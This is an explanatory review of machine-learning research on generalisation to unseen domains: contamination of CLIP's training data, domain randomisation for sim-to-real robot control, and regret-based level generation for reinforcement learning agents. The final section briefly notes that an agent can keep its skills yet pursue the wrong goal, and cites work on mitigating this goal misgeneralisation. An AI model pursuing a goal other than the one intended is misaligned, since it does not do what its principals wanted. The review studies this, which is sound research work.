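A network that has never seen the pencil sketches in a test can still benefit from training on thousands of other pencil sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call this domain contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. An earlier study led by Mayilvahanan had removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP stayed robust. The new analysis found that at least 6.4% of the images left in that training set, or around 11 million, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics.

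To remove renditions altogether, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million images. They used most of the labelled images to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted for each group belonged there. This gave 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also removed images of the wrong kind from the standard test sets.

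They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of equal size.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions more than halved accuracy on them but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison with the first. The random sample also contains many images that the strict classifiers could not place, such as collages. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales.

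The network trained only on photographs still classified 17.8% of the renditions correctly, far above chance. When the shifted test images were photographs, it was as robust as the network trained on the full web collection. Domain contamination therefore explains much of CLIP's success with renditions, but not its advantage over ImageNet networks on unusual photographs.

They also varied the ratio of renditions to photographs while keeping the total number of images fixed. They report the best ratio as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption, so only an even mixture falls within both ranges. When they instead added renditions to fixed sets of photographs, networks trained on larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs seem to supply features useful for renditions, but a small number of renditions helps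 more than a large number of extra photographs.

### Other styles as training for a new one

Kempf and colleagues tested whether more varied training data helps a network handle a style missing from that data. They started with a dataset made up almost entirely of photographs and added artwork from DomainNet, whose non-photographic domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called "quickdraw". The training sets were similar in size, and the test always used sketches of the same classes.

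| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

*Each of the last three rows adds its sketches to the mixture in the second row.*

Adding the four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the tested classes. The models did generalise to an unseen style, although clip art and paintings are more like sketches than photographs are.

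Surprisingly, adding some sketches slightly lowered accuracy (third row). CLIP had to choose among all DomainNet classes, including those whose sketches it had been trained on. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of those classes. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the added sketches showed classes that were not among the possible answers, which supports this explanation.

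CLIP clearly failed to generalise to doodles. Even with the other styles in training, it correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles but only 1.7% from the other classes. Removing all mention of style from the captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the other classes was still only 0.7%. The internal features and neurons that CLIP used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for other styles. Variety seems to help when the network handles several styles in the same way, but adding more styles does not guarantee this.

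### Splitting the test by what pretraining already covers

Fine-tuning methods for domain generalisation now often start from CLIP, so a good score may come from the method, from CLIP's pretraining, or from both. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, try to separate these by measuring how well the pretrained model matches each test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of a caption naming the label, such as "a photo of a dog".

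They applied it to five of DomainBed's datasets. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many were mislabelled, and those above 0.40, because they often contained the object's name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, roughly where the accuracy of fine-tuned networks begins to climb, though they acknowledge that this threshold is somewhat subjective.

Every method started from the same CLIP model and used its developers' recommended settings. One method, CLIPood, averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and uses CLIP's text network in its loss.

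| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

*Average accuracy on unseen domains, except in the last row.*

Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) lowered CLIP's score on average. CORAL, which matches feature statistics between domains, did no better than ERM on either part. The more successful methods average weights or keep the network close to its pretrained state, so part of their advantage comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining.

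Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features rather than learning new ones that generalise. Their results for CLIPood support this: it trails training on the test domain by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and by 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Images from wildlife cameras account for much of both gaps, which shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points without them.

However, CLIPood gained 9.0 points over CLIP without fine-tuning on the poorly aligned images and only 5.7 on the others. Fine-tuning therefore helps where pretraining left room for improvement. Some poorly aligned images are also hard to classify, for example because the labelled object is small, and even training on the test domain gave much lower accuracy on them.

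Teterwak and colleagues measured how similar each test image was to its closest match in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images. This similarity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much less well than the alignment score did. Having similar images in the pretraining data is apparently not enough if the model has not learned to connect them with the right label.

### Feature contamination

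Varied pretraining might also help by changing how a network stores its features. In *Feature Contamination* (2024), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first took pretrained models such as CLIP and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce the pretrained models' features on images from the training distribution. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features.

The students did about as well as their teachers on new images from the training distribution. But on shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the pretrained models, and they did worse still on wildlife photographs and DomainNet. So an objective that applies only to the training images leaves much of the problem unsolved, even if it specifies the desired features directly.

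Zhang and colleagues propose that networks also learn features that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, and each image has two features. The animal's shape is $+0.6$ for cows and $-0.6$ for camels, while brightness is $+0.5$ for both, because all the training photographs were taken in daylight. For a neuron that counts towards "cow", a training step changes the two weights in proportion to these amounts:

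| Image | Shape weight | Brightness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Camel | +0.6 | −0.5 |

In a linear network, both kinds of image change the weights, so the changes to the brightness weight cancel. In a ReLU network, only the images that activate a neuron change its weights. If a neuron responds only to cows, nothing cancels the +0.5, so the neuron comes to depend on brightness as well as shape.

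With weights of 0.6 on shape and 0.5 on brightness, the neuron's output for a cow in daylight is $0.36+0.25=0.61$. At night, if brightness is $-0.8$, the sum is $0.36-0.40=-0.04$, which ReLU turns into zero. The neuron no longer responds to the cow, although the cow's shape has not changed. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination, and prove that it occurs in a class of two-layer ReLU networks but not in the corresponding linear ones. Brightness was not spuriously correlated with the label here, so a penalty on unstable relations between cues and labels has nothing obvious to penalise.

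Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps background features but represents them separately from the useful ones, so that a linear classifier can ignore them. This would be a benefit beyond exposure to the test domain. But the student experiment cannot separate this benefit from the effect of exposure, because the teachers may have been trained on images like those in the shifted tests, while the students were not. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this possibility by citing the earlier study that removed near-duplicates, but that study left millions of renditions in the training set.

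Kempf and colleagues' experiments with controlled mixtures are better evidence that pretraining can improve features. Accuracy on sketches rose by more than ten points without any DomainNet sketches in training. In a version of the experiment with a larger base collection, the overlap between the most important features for different styles also rose by 4.1 points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art. This increase is modest, but it fits the idea that variety leads a network to use the same features across styles.

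### What counts as evidence for an objective

To show that a new objective improved CLIP's generalisation, a researcher needs to compare the fine-tuned model with both the original pretrained model and one fine-tuned with ERM from the same starting weights. On the well-aligned PACS images, for example, CLIP scored 98.5% before fine-tuning, higher than after fine-tuning with any of the methods. Even ImageNet has some contamination, since at least 0.4% of its training images (about 5,000) are renditions by the strict count of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

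Choosing test data that pretraining did not cover is harder. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), Son, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging the novelty of its images and of its class names. Fine-tuned CLIP tended to do worse on datasets further from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between distance and performance. The correlation was only −0.10 for image novelty alone, compared with −0.61 for class names, so this evaluation may test new kinds of object more than new styles.

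They also tried to make CLIP forget some domains by training it so that a classifier could not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing to train it on other captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%. This takes much less compute than retraining CLIP, but the forgetting is incomplete, and accuracy on ImageNet also fell by about five points.

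Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet with several methods, including their own, CLIP-DCA.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet renditions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| DANN | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| WiSE-FT | 72.9% | 43.0% |
| MIRO | 74.1% | 33.2% |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.3% | 60.3% |

MIRO and WiSE-FT improved accuracy on ImageNet but did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on its renditions. DANN, which is designed to remove all information about the domain from the features, did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, both on the renditions and on average over the 33 datasets.

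CLIP-DCA instead trains the image network to recognise styles, while discouraging the part that classifies objects from using them. It learns about styles from 4,096 computer-generated images in 512 styles, so its gain on renditions could come from those images rather than from the objective. Son and colleagues tested this by adding the parts of the method one at a time, with extra captioned images in every run. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 49.0% over the 33 datasets. Training on the generated styles without separating them from classification gave 49.1%, adding the separation gave 50.8%, and the full method gave 52.1%. The second and third runs used the same generated images, so the 1.7-point difference between them is better evidence for the objective than the full method's 3.1-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

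## Does training on randomised simulations carry over to the real world?

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's properties at random during training, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range it covers. Engineers create the variety themselves and know the right answer for every example, whereas CLIP gets its variety from hundreds of millions of internet images. Some robots trained only in simulation now succeed about 90% of the time on real tasks, but robots often still do worse in reality than in simulation. The method gives little protection when the real world differs in a property that nobody thought to vary.

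### The reality gap

Robots that learn by trial and error need many attempts, and early mistakes can damage the robot. Practising in a simulator is faster and safer, but no simulator is exact. The simulated friction may be slightly wrong, the simulator may leave out worn gears or bending parts, and its images may not look like those from a real camera. Roboticists call these differences the reality gap.

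Domain randomisation trains one network across many versions of the simulator:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_\phi}\big[L(\theta;\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a list of simulator settings, such as friction and lighting, and $P_\phi$ is the distribution engineers draw them from. $L(\theta;\xi)$ is the expected loss of a network with weights $\theta$ under those settings. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, the loss is the negative of the total reward. This is the ordinary training objective (ERM) applied to deliberately varied data. Unlike Group DRO, it minimises the average loss, so rare settings have little effect.

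Engineers who control the training data can break a spurious correlation. If they redrew the digits in Colored MNIST and chose each colour by tossing a coin, colour would match the label only 50% of the time in training. ERM would then rely on shape and be right 75% of the time, whatever the colours in the test. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains more generally that if the label does not depend on a randomised property, minimising the average loss encourages the network to ignore that property. However, the engineers must already know that colour is irrelevant.

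The best action often depends on friction, so a robot has to either find actions that work at many levels of friction or estimate the level as it goes.

### Locating objects from crude pictures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They gave every simulated surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern, and also varied the lights, the camera position and up to ten distracting objects, without trying to make the images realistic.

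On 480 real images, the error averaged about 1.0 cm when the object was alone, 1.2 cm with other objects present, and 1.6 cm when one of them partly hid it. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the reality gap remained. The position estimates were still accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Accuracy fell sharply when the training scenes used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 texture sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so varied textures mattered more than varied object positions. Most of the networks started from ImageNet weights, but random starting weights did nearly as well when there was plenty of simulated data.

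Leaving out one kind of variation could make a network much less accurate on real images. When Tobin and colleagues trained without distracting objects, the error on real images that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The error on images of the object alone rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, so testing only on those images would have missed the problem.

### Pushing a puck with inaccurate physics

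Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. Each attempt used new values for 95 parameters, such as the mass of each part of the arm, which varied from a quarter to four times its default value. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

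| Network | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Receives the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Without randomisation, the arm never succeeded in the real world. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because the 22-point difference between the networks with and without memory has a standard error of about 15 points.

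When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the real puck, which reduced the friction, the network with memory still succeeded 91% of the time.

They then retrained this network, leaving one factor at a time out of the randomisation. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Randomising dozens of other parameters did not make up for leaving out any one of these.

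### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing 95 ranges by hand is slow. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this step at OpenAI. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), starts with a single value for each parameter, based on measurements of the real robot where possible. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a parameter and one end of its range at random. Fix the parameter at that end and draw the others from their current ranges.
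2. Run the network and record how many goals it achieves.
3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed amount. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.

Between these tests, the network trains on settings drawn from the full current ranges.

Suppose the cube's width ranges from 5.5 to 5.9 cm, the thresholds for narrowing and widening that range are 10 and 20 goals, and each change is 0.1 cm. If the hand averages 24 goals with 5.9 cm cubes, the upper end moves to 6.0 cm. If it averages 7 goals with 5.5 cm cubes, the lower end moves to 5.6 cm. In the actual experiment, the range eventually grew to 4.9–6.6 cm, and simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s².

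Akkaya and colleagues first compared ADR with hand-chosen ranges on an easier task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. Both networks trained for about two weeks with the same settings. In simulation, they averaged 40.5 successes in a row with ADR and 42.5 with hand-chosen ranges, out of a maximum of 50. On the real hand, they averaged 13.3 with ADR and 2.7 with hand-chosen ranges. The simulated scores did not predict this difference, much as the accuracy of copies of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did little to predict their accuracy on pixelated ones.

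In the team's earlier project, a network trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When they tested the same network again, it averaged only 4.0, presumably because they had since changed the hardware and the simulation. They had not retuned the ranges for the new setup, so the comparison with ADR mainly shows that ADR avoids the need for such tuning.

Widening the ranges gradually also speeds up learning. Networks trained on wide, fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly than the one trained with ADR, and those with the widest ranges took longest.

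### The Rubik's Cube hand

For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out which moves to make, and the network had to carry them out with one robot hand. In each trial, the hand had to scramble a solved cube, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full scramble took 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 steps in total. Completing the first 22 steps counted as half a scramble, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns.

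| Training | How the network knew the face angles | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

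*Ten trials on the real hand for each row.*

The full scramble is close to a worst case, since almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter-turns. But the 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, both with a cube that had built-in sensors to measure its face angles.

Only the first two rows are a fair test of ADR, and neither network got far. The others trained for months with more computing power, so their success is not due to wider ranges alone. Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the ranges by the average logarithm of their widths:

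$$H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\big(\phi_i^{\text{high}}-\phi_i^{\text{low}}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and doubling every range adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to $H$. $H$ was −0.084 for the two-week ADR network, 0.467 for the third row and 0.479 for the fourth. The months-long runs therefore had ranges about 1.7 to 1.8 times as wide as the two-week run. The fourth row's ranges were only about 1% wider than the third's, and with ten trials each, chance could explain the difference in their scores.

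The effect of randomisation is clearest in the separate network that tracked the cube through cameras. When it was trained without randomised images, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, about what random guessing would give. Training with randomised images raised the error in simulation to 6.5° but cut the error in reality to 7.8°.

The team also disturbed the hand in ways they had not trained it for. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition. They did not measure how often it failed, so these tests show some robustness but not how much.

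### Working out the physics from experience

A robot with memory can learn about its surroundings from the results of its actions. If a gentle push moves a puck a long way, for example, friction is probably low, and the next push should be gentler. Akkaya and colleagues argue that ADR encourages this form of meta-learning because the training environments are too varied for a network to memorise a solution for each one, so it has to learn a general way of adapting. On the real robot, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes.

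In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand's later flips of the cube took about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the next flip was slower, and then the hand sped up again. A sudden change in the simulated physics also slowed the hand and caused more failures. After they disabled a joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell.

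They also trained a small second network to predict from the hand network's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a trial but were soon more than 80% accurate. Its predictions of the cube's mass were only 50–60% accurate, perhaps because mass matters less when turning faces. On the block task, size predictions were 68% accurate for the network trained on the narrowest ranges and 83% accurate for the one trained on the widest.

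Together, these results are good evidence that the network identifies some properties of its environment and adapts to them. But the tests took place in simulation, mostly with parameter values from the training ranges, so they are weaker evidence of how well the network can adapt to real effects that the simulator leaves out.

### Random changes to photographs

Image augmentation applies the same idea to existing pictures, for example by flipping them or adding noise. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes augmentation as very similar to domain randomisation but limited to changes in the finished image. A simulator can also move the camera behind an object or change the direction of the light.

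Augmentation is useful when engineers have only one training domain, because an invariance penalty needs at least two domains to compare. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) trained AlexNet on the photographs in PACS and tested it on the dataset's other three styles.

| Method | Art paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.4% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
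| Random augmentation | 49.1% | 41.8% | 57.5% | 49.4% |
| Random augmentation with weight averaging | 57.0% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 58.4% |

Random augmentation alone raised accuracy on sketches by more than 15 points but lowered it on paintings by five. The augmentation may have made the network rely less on colour and texture, which sketches lack but paintings share with photographs.

Cho and Chunara suggest that different augmentations push the weights in opposing directions, so the network forgets what it learned from earlier ones. To reduce this, they regularly average the 80% of weights that have changed most with a saved copy. As evidence, they show that a network trained on rotated digits forgets most of them when retrained on digits turned by a further 90°. But that experiment applied the rotations one after the other, whereas random augmentation mixes transformations throughout training.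 Weight averaging may also help because the errors of different versions of a network partly cancel, so reduced forgetting may not be the main reason for the gain.

### Missing factors and overly wide ranges

ADR chooses how far to vary each parameter, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that people still choose which parameters to vary. The survey also notes that varying a simulation's appearance cannot correct errors in its physics. Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover unknown effects by adding disturbances generated by random networks, but these could still miss something important.

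Making every range very wide is also risky, because it can make a robot overly cautious. Suppose a walking robot slips above a certain speed, which depends on the floor, and a fall is so damaging that it must never slip. If the limits on the training floors range from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, the best fixed speed is 0.8. If they range from 0.2 to 1.8, the best fixed speed is 0.2, even if the real floor allows 1.0. A robot with memory could start slowly and speed up after testing its grip.

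An experiment in *AffordSim* (2026) gives some idea of how the range of object positions used in training affects real-world success. Robots learned in simulation to put a banana on a plate, with different limits on how far the objects could be from their usual positions. In the real-world test, positions varied within 10 cm.

| Range of positions in training | Simulated demonstrations | Real success |
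|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% |

*Results for π0.5, the most successful of the five models, with ten trials per row.*

Training on a range somewhat wider than the real one seems to have helped, although the extra demonstrations may have contributed. More than doubling the demonstrations to cover 30 cm brought no visible benefit. The final drop is a single trial, so it is not evidence of harm.

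Engineers usually calibrate the simulator and then randomise around the measured values, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes. The ranges can then be fairly narrow. In *SimVLA* (2026), for example, the camera's angle varies by up to 5° in either direction and the robot's static friction coefficient varies from 0.7 to 1.0. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), the most advanced adaptive methods use real-world data to adjust the simulator during training.

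### Robots in 2025 and 2026

In one of the strongest recent results, *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another and turns around. A teacher network first learned the task in simulation with access to the exact positions of all the objects. A student network then learned to imitate the teacher using only camera images and readings from the robot's joints. The team randomised lighting, materials, image quality, camera position and delays during the student's training.

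The real robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials (92%) without real-world training. A person with over 1,000 hours of practice controlling the robot remotely succeeded every time, and someone with about an hour succeeded 73% of the time. Xue and colleagues also matched the simulated hand and cameras to the real ones, so the robot's success does not come from randomisation alone. They note that training in simulation already transfers routinely for legged walking, while most successes in handling objects have been on tabletops and narrow tasks.

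*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares fixed ranges and ADR with a method in which a large pretrained model guides the choice of ranges.

| Method | Pick and place, simulated | Pick and place, real | Stacking, simulated | Stacking, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges | 93.2% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| ADR | 94.1% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 65.1% |
| Guided by a pretrained model | 96.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |

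With fixed randomisation ranges, success rates fell by 22 to 30 percentage points in the real world. With the new method, they fell by only 5 to 7 points and averaged 78.2% over six real tasks. However, the method's developers ran the comparison. The method also uses additional types of sensor, so better ranges may explain only part of the improvement.

In *ARSTAG* (2026), robots trained on simulated demonstrations performed seven real-world tasks. One standard method succeeded 57.5% to 77.5% of the time, and a fine-tuned π0.5 reached 92.5% at grasping a brick. Precise tasks, such as stacking small blocks and inserting screws, were still difficult in exploratory trials.

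Researchers disagree about what is most useful to vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that changing the camera position and table height improved real-world success more than changing the background, lighting or clutter. In *VLK* (2026), randomised lighting raised a humanoid's walking success from 41% to 87%, while randomised camera settings raised it only to 48%. But the walking test took place in simulation and varied only lighting and camera settings, so it measured robustness to the same kinds of change seen in training. The best choice probably depends on the robot, its task and the changes it will meet.

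How often the settings change may also matter. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, drawing a new background or camera position for every image, instead of once per attempt, raised real-world success by roughly 3% to 8%. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, go further by simulating several differently randomised versions at once, for example ten, so that the robot learns actions that account for several possible outcomes. They report that the robot could catch objects reliably in the real world without further training.

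Engineers who can collect real demonstrations can combine them with simulated ones. *Physical AI* describes a project that trained robots on such a mixture, which raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. Because this training includes real-world data, its success is not evidence of generalisation to an unseen domain.

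## Do agents trained on generated levels cope with new ones?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Training adjusts the agent's network to increase the total reward, called the return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Agents usually cope with new game levels if they have trained on thousands of levels from the same generator. Training on levels that expose their weaknesses can prepare them for harder levels. But an agent can keep its skills in a new level and still pursue the wrong goal.

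### Memorised levels

Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on the levels used for training. An agent can do well on such a test by memorising which actions work at which moment, so a high score does not prove that it has learned to play the game.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need and keep some for testing. The team trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, giving every agent the same total amount of play.

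| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

*Share of CoinRun levels solved, averaged over five runs.*

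After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network almost closed this gap when trained on 16,000 levels, but with 100 it did no better on new levels than the shallower one.

The number of training levels an agent needs to cope with new ones depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training levels. On CoinRun, making some of the agents' actions random improved generalisation more than standard remedies such as a weight penalty, but the agents with random actions also trained for twice as long as those with the weight penalty.

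The same group then built Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers suggest that easy levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

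They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each agent moving on only after solving the current level. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order in the test, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

These experiments measure the easier form of generalisation, because the training and test levels come from the same generator. Training on more levels is ordinary training with more data.

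### Choosing levels by regret

A random generator may almost never produce the levels that matter most. For example, scattering walls at random rarely makes a maze. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed that engineers specify only what can vary, such as wall positions, and let an algorithm choose levels to suit the agent's current abilities. They call this unsupervised environment design. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the choice of levels does not depend on the agent.

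Their algorithm looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best achievable one. If $U(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

The aim is a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, which is the minimax regret objective:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

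An example extended from one by Dennis and colleagues shows how this differs from training on random or worst-case levels. A robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor. In 90% of random levels the corridor is clear, and in the other 10% a pit makes delivery impossible.

| Policy | Return, clear corridor | Return, pit | Average on random levels | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
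| Rush ahead | 100 | −50 | 85 | −50 | 50 |
| Check each step | 90 | −1 | 80.9 | −1 | 10 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Training on random levels favours rushing, because pits are too rare to affect the average much. A worst-case objective favours standing still, because rushing and checking both lose something at the pit. Minimax regret favours checking each step, because the robot's return is then only 10 below the best achievable in the clear corridor (90 instead of 100) and 1 below it at the pit (−1 instead of 0).

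Regret excludes losses that no policy could avoid, whereas a worst-case objective includes them. A generator that uses a worst-case objective is therefore rewarded for producing impossible levels, from which an agent learns very little. Worst-case objectives for classifiers, such as Group DRO, can similarly give most weight to a group with errors that no classifier could avoid.

### PAIRED and its successors

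Nobody usually knows the best achievable return on a new level. The method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. Training repeats three steps:

1. A generator network builds a level.
2. The main agent and the second agent each try the level several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average return.
3. The generator and the second agent learn to increase this difference, and the main agent learns to reduce it.

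Both agents score zero on an impossible level, so the generator gains nothing from it. The generator gains most from the easiest level that only the second agent can solve, because an agent scores higher when it reaches the goal sooner. The second agent gets 0.82 if it needs 20% of the available time, but 0.64 if it needs 40%. As the main agent improves, the generator has to find harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues treat the generator and second agent as one side and the main agent as the other. They prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can do better, the main agent has a minimax regret policy. Training may never reach that point, so they tested the method on a grid where the generator placed the goal and up to 50 blocks, and the agent saw only the nearby squares. They used two difficult levels designed by a person for the test.

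| Training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

*Success over 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.*

PAIRED did best, but it still failed in most trials. It probably succeeded when it did because the generated levels contained corridors that, from the agent's position, looked much like parts of a maze. The generator's design also mattered a great deal. When the generator filled the grid square by square, agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version in the table. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the square-by-square generator produced too many impossible levels at the start, which left nothing for either agent to learn from.

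*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods that do without the second agent. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept, so it can turn a useful level into a harder one without having to draw one at random.

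One way to estimate regret without a second agent is to subtract the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever had on that level. If its highest return was 1.0 and it now averages 0.3, the estimate is 0.7. But if it has never solved the level, the estimate is zero, even if a better agent could solve it easily.

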